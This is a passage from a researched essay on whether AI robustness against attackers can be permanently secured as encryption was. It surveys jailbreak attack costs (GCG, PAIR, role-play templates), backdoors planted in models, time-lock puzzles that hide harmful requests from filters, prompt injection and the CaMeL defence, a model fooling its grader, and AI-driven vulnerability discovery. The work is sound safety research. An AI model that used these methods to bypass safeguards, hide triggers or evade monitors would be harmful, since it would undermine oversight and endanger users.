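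Canale also shows why results from small models can be too optimistic. Suppose a defender faces two kinds of attack. Stopping the first initially takes 99 units, and this amount grows as M^0.5. Stopping the second initially takes 1 unit, but this grows as M^1.2. At first the total grows with an exponent of about 0.51, and defence takes a shrinking share of the budget. After the model has grown a thousandfold, the exponent is about 0.89, and it continues to rise towards 1.2. A researcher who measured only small models would barely notice the kind of attack that eventually takes up most of the defence spending. In the spam data the exponent seemed to increase with model size, but this was not statistically significant.

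Defenders also have to direct their spending against the right attacks. Howe and colleagues trained some models against a much weaker attack that adds random tokens. Canale found that none of these models met the target against GCG, whose lowest success rates were still between 15% and 35%. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5, Canale planted a hidden behaviour with a secret trigger. A defender who knew the trigger could remove the behaviour with at most 256 training examples, but when the defender didn't know it, the behaviour survived safety training in four of the five models.

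### Cheap attacks stay cheap

GCG takes a lot of computing power, and larger models may offer less protection against attacks that need less of it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares GCG with two other attacks that try to make a model answer harmful requests. JailBroken puts the request into ready-made templates, such as a role-play in which the model has no rules. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request after each refusal. The targets included Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average computing power, in trillions of calculations, needed to succeed on half of the requests, and the share of requests that succeeded within ten steps.

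| Attack | Cost, 0.5 billion | Cost, 7 billion | Increase | Success, 0.5 billion | Success, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% | 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% | 97% |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% | 94% |

The larger model was about 15 times the size of the smaller one, so most of the twentyfold increase in GCG's cost probably comes from running a bigger model. An attacker can also avoid the increase by using a template, which costs less than 6% as much as GCG on the larger model and works more often. In the power law, A should therefore be the cost of the cheapest attack that works, and a defence that raises only the cost of more expensive attacks hardly changes it.

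An attacker can also develop an attack on a small model and use it against a larger one. Gibberish that the researchers optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion parameters. More rounds of optimisation hardly raised this rate, so a defender might be able to tolerate such attacks where an occasional failure is acceptable.

A single exponent can't describe a defence that makes one attack harder and another easier, as extra safety training sometimes did. Additional safety training for Qwen3-4B cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The researchers' explanation is that the training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's gibberish.

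All of these attacks took little compute in absolute terms. A full GCG test of 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, or at most about three minutes each. A twentyfold increase in compute may matter to someone who wants to attack millions of times, but not to someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

### Paying for robustness with time to think

Defenders can also spend computing power while a model is in use. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not adversarially train the models for the tasks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. In many cases, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models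 reasoned for longer. But there were "important exceptions", and the team also explored new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

Because the extra reasoning didn't depend on the form of the attack, this kind of defence could in principle protect against unforeseen attacks. Saturation requires that protection, which adversarial training has struggled to provide.

Later tests suggest that extra reasoning works best for models that are already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested several ways of adding reasoning across different models and kinds of attack, including attacks on images by someone with full access to the model. Its explanation is that reasoning helps a model follow its security instructions, but only if the model can still make sense of the input after the attacker has altered it. Adversarial training makes altered inputs more familiar. Weakening the attacks so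 that the inputs looked more normal allowed the less robust models to benefit from extra reasoning as well.

If this is right, adversarial training and reasoning time together improve robustness by more than the sum of their separate effects, and studies that vary only one of them may underestimate what a larger budget could achieve. It would also mean that developers of poorly defended models can't catch up just by giving them more reasoning time.

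A developer pays for adversarial training once per model, but pays for extra reasoning on every request. Suppose a service handles a million requests, ten of which are attacks, and extra reasoning costs one cent per request. The developer pays $10,000, or $1,000 per attack, even if each attack costs the attacker only a few dollars. The developer could save money by using extra reasoning only on suspicious requests, but attackers would then try to make their requests look ordinary. The cost matters less if the extra reasoning also gives ordinary users better answers.

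### When the attacker changes methods

Most of these studies chose their attack methods in advance and then varied how much effort went into the attack. The attacks were more than stored texts. GCG, for example, responds to the defence by searching for new tokens against each version of the model. But Howe and colleagues' attacker keeps adding tokens and running the same kind of search even after the defender has trained against exactly that, whereas a person would try a different method.

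Howe and colleagues' experiments show that a small change to an attack can matter a lot. The larger models kept most of their protection when the extra tokens were moved from the end of the text to nine tenths of the way through, but adversarial training did not reliably protect a model of any size when the tokens came at the beginning. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks differed from the standard ones much more than these did.

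A fixed attack therefore gives only an upper limit on the compute a clever attacker would need against a given defence. It doesn't limit the exponent b, since a better method could reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every level of defence and leave b unchanged. The defences in these studies weren't the best possible either. Howe and colleagues point out that training against changes to a model's internal signals takes less compute than using GCG and might shift the slope in the defender's favour. They also didn't test the layers of filters that large developers use.

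A new attack method suddenly lowers c in the power law. If it makes attacks 100 times cheaper, the defender has to spend 46 times as much to get back to the same position when b is 1.2, and 10,000 times as much when b is 0.5.

Such discoveries could easily outweigh a favourable exponent. If b is 1.2 and both sides double their spending every year, the cost of a successful attack, relative to the attacker's budget, grows about 15% a year. One discovery that made attacks 100 times cheaper would cancel 33 years of the defender's gains.

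## Could AI robustness be settled as encryption was?

Defenders need a very large advantage to absorb sudden discoveries by attackers, and modern encryption gives them one. Gleave and McLean chose it as their precedent in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Whether AI could follow it depends on why code-makers prevailed over code-breakers.

### Why code-makers won

Ciphers are thousands of years old, and for most of that time skilled opponents could break them. In the Second World War, the Allies and Germany both cracked many of each other's ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its key was too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), dates from 2001. Cryptographers have scrutinised it since and still believe it is secure in practice.

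A key is a secret string of ones and zeros, and someone who doesn't have it can try every possibility. DES has 56-bit keys, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. A machine that tests 100 billion keys a second (a speed chosen for illustration) would try them all in just over eight days. AES keys have at least 128 bits. The same machine would need about 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key, and a billion such machines would still need over 100 billion years.

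Each extra bit doubles the attacker's search but barely raises the user's cost. In the power law from the previous section, A = c × D^b, the exponent b was below 1 for adversarial training at a fixed model size. For encryption, suppose the user's cost D is proportional to the key length k, which is pessimistic. Since A is proportional to 2^k, the exponent is then

b = k × ln 2

or about 39 for a 56-bit key and 89 for a 128-bit key. If someone made the search 100 times cheaper, seven more bits would undo the damage, at an extra cost to the user of about 5%.

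This arithmetic holds only if attackers have no shortcut, and nobody has proved that AES has none. People trust AES because many experts have searched for a shortcut for over two decades and failed to find one. A defence for AI systems could earn trust in the same way, but it would need time. AES has stayed the same since 2001, while developers replace their AI models every few months, and evidence about one model may not carry over to the next.

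Encryption also didn't end espionage or theft. Attackers still steal keys, trick people into revealing passwords and exploit bugs in the programs that use the cipher. The code-makers' victory was narrow, but it almost completely stopped attackers from getting in by breaking the cipher itself.

### What a cipher has and an AI model lacks

Security for a cipher has an exact definition. In one standard test, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives one of them encrypted and guesses which it is. The cipher passes if no attacker with feasible computing power does noticeably better than chance. Researchers use a similar-looking definition for image classifiers, in which the label must stay correct after any change to the image below a certain size. But real attackers can also make changes that this definition doesn't cover, such as rotating the image or sticking a patch on it.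 For a chatbot, nobody can write down exactly which answers are harmful.

A cipher is also small. AES is a short, fixed procedure with one job, so experts can study every step. Some small problems in AI have complete solutions too. A program that searches every line of play at noughts and crosses can't lose. Gleave and McLean would not be surprised if researchers built a program that played a game as hard as poker and had a limit on how much an opponent could exploit it. A large language model, by contrast, has billions of learned parameters and has to respond usefully to almost any text.

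Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even if attackers know everything except the key, which only honest users have. A public chatbot has no equivalent of the key, because a jailbreak is just another user request. Prompt injection is a little different, since a digital signature could show whether the user or a stranger wrote a piece of text. But an agent that handles email still has to read the stranger's text, which can fool it even if the user's instructions are signed.

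Finally, encryption lets someone with the key read a message almost instantly, while someone without it would need billions of years. Attackers of AI systems mostly just run the model, as honest users do, but more often. FAR.AI estimates that finding a jailbreak at random costs at least 240 times as much for the best-protected flagship models as for the weakest one, which is about the same increase as adding eight bits to a cipher's key.

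It may still be possible to create such a gap. Every encrypted message has a key that opens it, and the message is safe because attackers can't find the key. Similarly, a model could have adversarial examples that no attacker could find with feasible computing power. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proved that this is possible for at least one learning task, and by its own account it was the first proof that limits on computing could help the defender. However, nobody has shown that recognising images or answering questions is like that task.

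### Does a robust model have to be less accurate?

If robustness always reduced accuracy, even a lasting solution might be too inaccurate to use. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable for some tasks.

In their example, a classifier guesses whether a label is +1 or −1. One clue matches the label 95% of the time. There are also d weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η times the label. With 10,000 weak clues and η at 0.03, each is almost useless by itself, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak clues.

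Now let an attacker move every clue by up to 0.06. The weak clues then point the wrong way on average, and a classifier that relies on them is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong clue hardly changes, since its value is always close to +1 or −1. More generally, if the strong clue is right with probability p and a classifier makes errors on a share δ of ordinary inputs, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

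With p at 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. One that is 96% accurate on ordinary inputs can reach at most 76% under attack, and one that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy is in the task itself.

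The proof depends on a task for which no classifier is both very accurate and robust. But *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between pictures in standard image collections and found that pictures of different things are too far apart for a small change to turn one into another, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. People can also recognise pictures after changes that fool a classifier, although Tsipras and colleagues point out that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using clues that people ignore.

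So an image classifier can probably be both robust and accurate, but it may be that nobody knows how to train one. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) observes that the usual methods for making classifiers robust to attack all significantly reduce ordinary accuracy.

### A solution that no budget can reach

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable. These reasons have very different implications for whether larger budgets will solve the problem.

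| Possible reason | What more money would achieve |
|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Nothing |
| Finding one takes too much training data | A solution, if the data is for sale |
| The data is sufficient, but the computation is infeasible | Very little |
| Researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet | Possibly a lasting solution |

Bubeck and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about the data, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of data is the obstacle to robustness. However, the procedure in their proof may take exponential time.

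Their main result is that finding a robust classifier may be computationally infeasible even when one exists. They constructed a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary way and has a classifier that resists even large changes to the input. But any algorithm that learns from averages over the data would need an exponential number of steps to find a classifier that resists even small changes. This broad class of algorithms includes the gradient methods behind today's neural networks.

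On such a task, the exponential growth that protects AES would work against the defender. If each additional input doubled the work, a computing budget a thousand times larger would cover only ten more inputs. Cheaper research wouldn't help much, because the bottleneck is computation.

Bubeck and colleagues designed their task to be hard, and they don't show that real tasks resemble it. Their proof also leaves out some algorithms, such as those that compare a new input with its nearest neighbours in the data, although they expect these to struggle too. They take people's ability to recognise images as evidence that robust classifiers exist. That ability is also a reason to hope that finding one is feasible, though evolving human vision may have taken a lot of computation.

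### When the attacker holds the key

Cryptography can also help attackers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's decision when the input contains a secret trigger. It can then sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as different last digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

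One version of the backdoor works in any model and uses a digital signature. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce. A bank that can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. Another version stays hidden even if the bank can inspect all the model's parameters and training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for simple models, including networks with a single hidden layer.

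Suppose somebody invented a training method that produced perfectly robust models. If an attacker could use it to plant this kind of backdoor, no efficient test could tell the backdoored model from a robust one, yet every input to the backdoored model would have an adversarial example. Customers therefore couldn't confirm that a model was robust just by examining it. They would also have to trust whoever trained it or verify the training, including the random numbers it used. An honest developer could still train a robust model for its own use.

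Defenders may not need to find the backdoor in advance. They could add random noise to each input to drown out the trigger, as long as they know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. They could also try to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible, using a game:

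1. The attacker chooses an honest function f, which labels every input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

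A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is small enough compared with 1/V. Here V is the largest number of inputs to which functions of the attacker's type can give every possible combination of labels, which measures how flexible that type is. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from random examples, then checks whether most of these functions agree with the suspect one on the suspect input. A backdoor that affects very few inputs rarely shows up in the examples, so the learned functions usually lack it.

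With realistic computing power, this defence works for any type of function that is efficient to learn. For decision trees, another defence takes even less computation if all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects few inputs has to sit at the end of a long series, so the defender only has to check whether the series was unusually long. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for general-purpose circuits, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so that the backdoor is unrecognisable. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, but that doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces anything like a scrambled one.

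The defender's success also depends on the trigger being chosen at random. Real attackers can usually choose their own trigger, which lets them hide it much more easily.

A newer result is better for defenders. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only plant a backdoor by slipping mislabelled examples into a model's training data. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise them by running the same training. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and had triggers that the defender couldn't learn to recognise.

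The defender in this result needs full access to the model and plenty of correctly labelled triggers. The second requirement is harder to meet because an attacker who has not yet used the backdoor won't have supplied any triggers. The result also doesn't cover attackers who can edit the parameters directly or interfere with the randomness in training. So the backdoors that are hardest to find probably require the help of an insider or a dishonest supplier.

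### What filters can't see

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that separate filters can't make every model safe.

Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve. The attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it, and so can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. A filter as powerful as the model might catch the request, but Ball and colleagues point out that it would need about as much computing power to run, and its owner would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

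Filtering the answers has limits too. Ball and colleagues consider answers whose harmfulness is hard for anyone to judge, such as a complicated business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain customers. They prove that even a filter with more computing power than the model can be unable to distinguish such harmful answers from safe ones.

Today's filters still have some use. Ball and colleagues built a model that solves hidden puzzles and obeys the instructions they contain, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. But they reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to be real. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. The proofs also concern filters outside the model, while some developers monitor its internal signals as well. Defenders therefore have reason to spend more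 of their budget on the model and its internals, and less on cheap external filters.

None of these theorems rules out the lasting solution that Gleave and McLean hoped for. Each concerns the worst case for some constructed task or model, and real systems may be easier to protect. But cryptographers had a specific problem whose difficulty grew much faster for attackers than for users, and robustness theorists have not yet found one for realistic AI systems.

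### Guarantees through noise

The closest thing to a cipher's security in machine learning is certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters a model's output. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), it works with any classifier without modification. It has four steps:

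1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Return the label that gets the most votes.
4. Use the votes to calculate a radius R, within which no change to the picture can alter the winning label.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the winning label's share of the votes, p_B is the runner-up's share and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the winner gets 99% of the votes against 1%, R is about 1.16. If it gets 90% against 10%, R falls to 0.64. To measure the size of a change, one squares the change in every colour value, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

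The method works because an attacker who changes the picture slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes can't change much. This holds for every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has invented yet. In this narrow sense, it is the kind of permanent win the 2023 argument depends on.

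In *DensePure* (2022), Xiao, Chen and colleagues improved the method by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. A diffusion model is a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. The table gives their results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the system labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label holds up to the stated radius.

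| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.0% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 1.5 | 80.2% | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | 67.8% | 42.2% |
| 3.0 | 67.8% | 25.8% |

The unprotected classifier gets 88.6% of unaltered pictures right, so the robustness tax is about 5 percentage points for the smallest radius and 21 points for the largest. The tax grows with the radius because a larger radius requires more noise, which hides detail.

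Even the larger changes are tiny. In a picture with 150,000 colour values between 0 and 1, a change of size 1.5, spread evenly, moves each value by about 0.004, or one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The same change concentrated in a single black pixel would not turn it white. Gleave and McLean's essay gives the radii as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, 255 times smaller than those in Xiao and colleagues' table, but even a change of 1.5 would be invisible if spread evenly.

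Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 rose considerably, from 29% with a 2019 smoothing method to 54.6% with DensePure three years later. It's less clear how much it has improved since. *DiffSmooth* (2023) claims 53.0% at the same radius but only 48.2% at a radius of 1.0. The two figures can't both be right for the best version of one method, since a picture certified at the larger radius is also certified at the smaller one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times faster certification.

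Speed matters because certificates take a lot of computing. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), the forerunner of DensePure, used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture. DensePure cleans each copy 40 times, taking ten steps each time. If it also used 10,000 copies, certifying one picture would take four million passes through the diffusion model.

More computing also adds very little protection. With 10,000 votes, even a unanimous result only shows with 99.9% confidence that p_A is above 99.93%, which limits the radius R to about 3.2σ. To double this limit without adding more noise, the defender would need about 90 billion votes, or nine million times as much work. In encryption, by contrast, doubling the key length squares the number of keys an attacker has to try.

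The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside the radius. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, explains that smoothing covers additive changes, where the attacker adds something to each input number. An attacker can easily exceed the radius by rotating the picture, which a person can still recognise just as easily. Gleave and McLean also cite evidence that making a model more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another.

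Robustness is even harder to guarantee for language. The attacker wrote the entire email that made OpenAI's browser agent send a resignation letter, so a guarantee covering small changes to a harmless email would not have helped. Counting changed words is also a poor way to define a small change, because a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction, and a good model should respond to it.

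### Securing the system around the model

Even if nobody can stop attackers from fooling a model, developers can limit what a fooled model can do. CaMeL, a 2025 design for AI agents that use tools, takes this approach to prompt injection. It treats the language model as a black box that may fail and puts the protection in ordinary software around it.

In CaMeL, a plan for using the tools is a short program in a restricted version of Python. The system labels each piece of data with its origin. Before running a tool, it checks whether its rules allow data from that origin to be used in that way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which adapts the design for companies, compares this with a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which programs and connections an agent can use. If a sandbox lets an agent send email, it can't stop an injected prompt from making the agent send confidential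 data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block the message because of where the data came from.

For the resignation letter, a suitable rule would bar text in an incoming email from starting a new task or deciding whom the agent writes to. The attacker's instructions might still fool the model, but the software would block the letter. Better wording would not help the attacker, because the software checks only where the instructions came from.

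This kind of protection shares much of what made encryption work. Its rules are exact, and the software that enforces them is far smaller than a language model, so people can examine it closely. Its labels separate the user's instructions from a stranger's, which is part of what a key does in encryption. If the rules are right and the software has no bugs, no attacker can break the rules, however much they spend.

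Both conditions can fail. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some features of Python make programs hard to analyse before they run, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that are certain to end. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a company with hundreds of tools may need thousands of them. One careless exception could undo the rest.

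The rules also don't ensure that the content is true. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the sender can still make the model write a false one, since the rules allow summaries. An agent that compares suppliers might follow every rule and still recommend the wrong supplier because of something hidden on that supplier's website. These errors are closer to the bounded losses that Gleave and McLean would tolerate than to a catastrophe, although a false summary could do great harm, depending on who reads it and when.

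Security of this kind makes an agent less useful. People often want an agent to act on what it reads, for example to pay the invoices in an inbox or do whatever a colleague's message asks. A strict rule blocks these tasks along with the attacks. The system can ask the user for permission instead, but someone who has to approve fifty actions a day will soon approve them without reading them. This loss of usefulness is another form of the robustness tax, and it would grow as people handed more of the economy to AI systems, because much of the systems' value would come from acting without supervision.

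CaMeL's approach does little to prevent jailbreaks, because the harmful request comes from the user and the answer itself may be harmful. It's no better at protecting helper models. When a system in training fools the model that grades it, the damage is a wrong grade, which the software around the grader can't detect.

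## What has AI-driven bug finding done for attackers and defenders in software?

Designs like CaMeL protect an AI agent only if the ordinary software around it has no exploitable bugs. In 2026 AI systems became very good at finding and exploiting such bugs, so software security became the closest thing so far to a real test of the 2023 argument. Attackers and defenders both got much cheaper labour within a few months, when the stakes were already high. Defenders also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because a properly fixed software bug is gone for good.

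### The case for defenders

A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing a new version. One fix then protects everybody who installs it, including against attackers who had been saving that flaw for later. If serious flaws are few enough, the company can eventually find them all, which is the saturation stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thinks this has become realistic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) describes two searches of Firefox with Anthropic's models. The first used Claude Opus 4.6 and led to fixes for 22 security bugs. The second used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, and led to fixes for 271.

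Before this, Mozilla had considered it unrealistic to remove every exploitable flaw, so it aimed to make attacks too expensive for anyone without a practically unlimited budget. Its automated tools missed flaws that an expert could find by reading the code, and such experts were scarce. An attacker could have an expert spend months looking for a single flaw, but Mozilla couldn't check all its code that thoroughly. A model that finds whatever an expert can find makes thorough checks cheap, so attackers lose this advantage.

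Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite." It notes that Mythos Preview found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and doubts that future models will find entirely new kinds of flaw. Mythos Preview's results are weak evidence for this, because a search can't reveal what it missed. A better reason, which Mozilla also gives, is that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether each part was correct, which limits how strange its flaws can be. Mozilla warns that this could change if AI systems write code too complicated for people to understand.

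Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

### Are software flaws sparse or dense?

Security researchers have long disagreed about how many flaws software contains. If a program has few, each fix removes a noticeable part of what attackers could use. If it has many, attackers can find another one, and a defender could fix hundreds without making the program much safer.

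One way to tell is to see how often independent searches find the same flaw. If one search finds a flaws, another finds b and they have m in common, a simple estimate of the total is

N ≈ a × b / m

Suppose an attacker and a defender each find 50 flaws in a program. If 25 are the same, the program has about 100 flaws, and the defender's fixes leave the attacker with half of the 50. If only one is the same, the program has about 2,500 flaws, and the attacker can still use 49. These estimates assume that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two searches with similar AI models will tend to find the same easy flaws, so the estimate will be too low, and defenders may think they are nearly finished when they aren't.

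The best public record of a long search for bugs comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet that has roughly 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on his blog. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl before anyone tried the AI model Mythos on it. Perhaps a dozen or more of those bugs were security flaws. In May 2026, someone ran Mythos on curl's 178,000 lines of code, and it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing" and observed that new bugs were getting harder to find as the team fixed the easy ones.

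People kept finding flaws despite this apparent start of saturation. By late May the project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The project had published 188 in the nearly three decades up to May.

An Anthropic scanning service then reported 45 more in a single email. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the remaining report had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have introduced the weakness it described. The overloaded team had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so it might have accepted more than five a year earlier.

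These figures suggest that curl has many minor flaws but few serious ones. As of late May, the most recent flaw the team had rated high severity dated from October 2023, despite all the searching since. This partly supports Mozilla's view, because attackers mostly want serious flaws, but they can also combine several minor ones into a serious attack. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that Mythos did this in tests on more than fifty code repositories belonging to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. A defender who fixes only the serious flaws may therefore leave an attacker enough minor ones to combine.

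Curl also has unusually few flaws. It is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and Stenberg expects projects that have never used AI tools to have a huge number of flaws. Even in Firefox, which was already well defended, a stronger model found twelve times as many vulnerabilities as Mozilla had fixed after the previous search.

Software also keeps changing. Suppose programmers introduce r new flaws a month and defenders find and fix a share p of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws then settles at

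r / p

If a program gains 10 new flaws a month and developers fix 5% of its existing flaws each month, the total levels off at about 200. If AI tools raise the share fixed to 50%, the total falls to about 20. But if programmers also use AI to write ten times as much code with the same rate of mistakes, it goes back up to about 200.

### Better at finding flaws, or at using them?

An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for public evidence on each skill. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview's score was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

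Epoch AI found it harder to say how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, reports of high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for defensive work, so much of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model. AISLE, one of the companies whose tools had searched curl, claims that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos.

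Skill at writing exploits also helps defenders. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so defenders waste less time on false alarms. They can also run the exploit against the repaired program to test the fix.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version did better and could also complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

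Both networks were poorly defended, and AISI had planted a route through each. For "Zero Energy" it spent five months building a network with much stronger protection and no planted route. The models had to reach the administrator's password data for the company's research systems. Two models succeeded, although AISI had predicted that none released in 2026 would, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for Zero Energy.

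| Simulated network | Reported in 2026 | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
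| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). An expert's 20 hours on the much easier first network would cost $3,000 at an illustrative rate of $150 an hour. Defenders can use a model for the same low price to attack their own network, then close whatever route it finds. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar effort, in which AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems.

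The Zero Energy result has large caveats. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. One standard Windows protection was also off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach internal services from the start, though they still had no login details. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could make the models more dangerous than they were in its tests.

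### Finding a flaw is only the first step

A software flaw stops being useful to attackers only after someone finds it, someone writes and tests a fix, and users install the fix. AI has made finding flaws far quicker and often helps with writing fixes, but it does much less to speed up testing and installing them.

Suppose defenders get a new model 120 days before attackers have anything as good. They take 30 days to find a flaw and 30 days to fix it, which leaves 60 days for people to install the fix. The table shows how many machines would still be vulnerable when the attackers catch up, depending on how quickly people install updates. These figures are for illustration only.

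| Time for half of the remaining machines to update | Still vulnerable after 60 days | Still vulnerable if finding the flaw takes 1 day instead of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| 30 days | 25% | 13% |
| 90 days | 63% | 50% |

A browser that updates itself would be in the first row, and defenders of such software gain a lot from early access. A hospital with old equipment might be in the last row or worse. Finding the flaw almost instantly would help the hospital less than installing fixes twice as fast, which would reduce the share of its machines left vulnerable from 63% to 40%.

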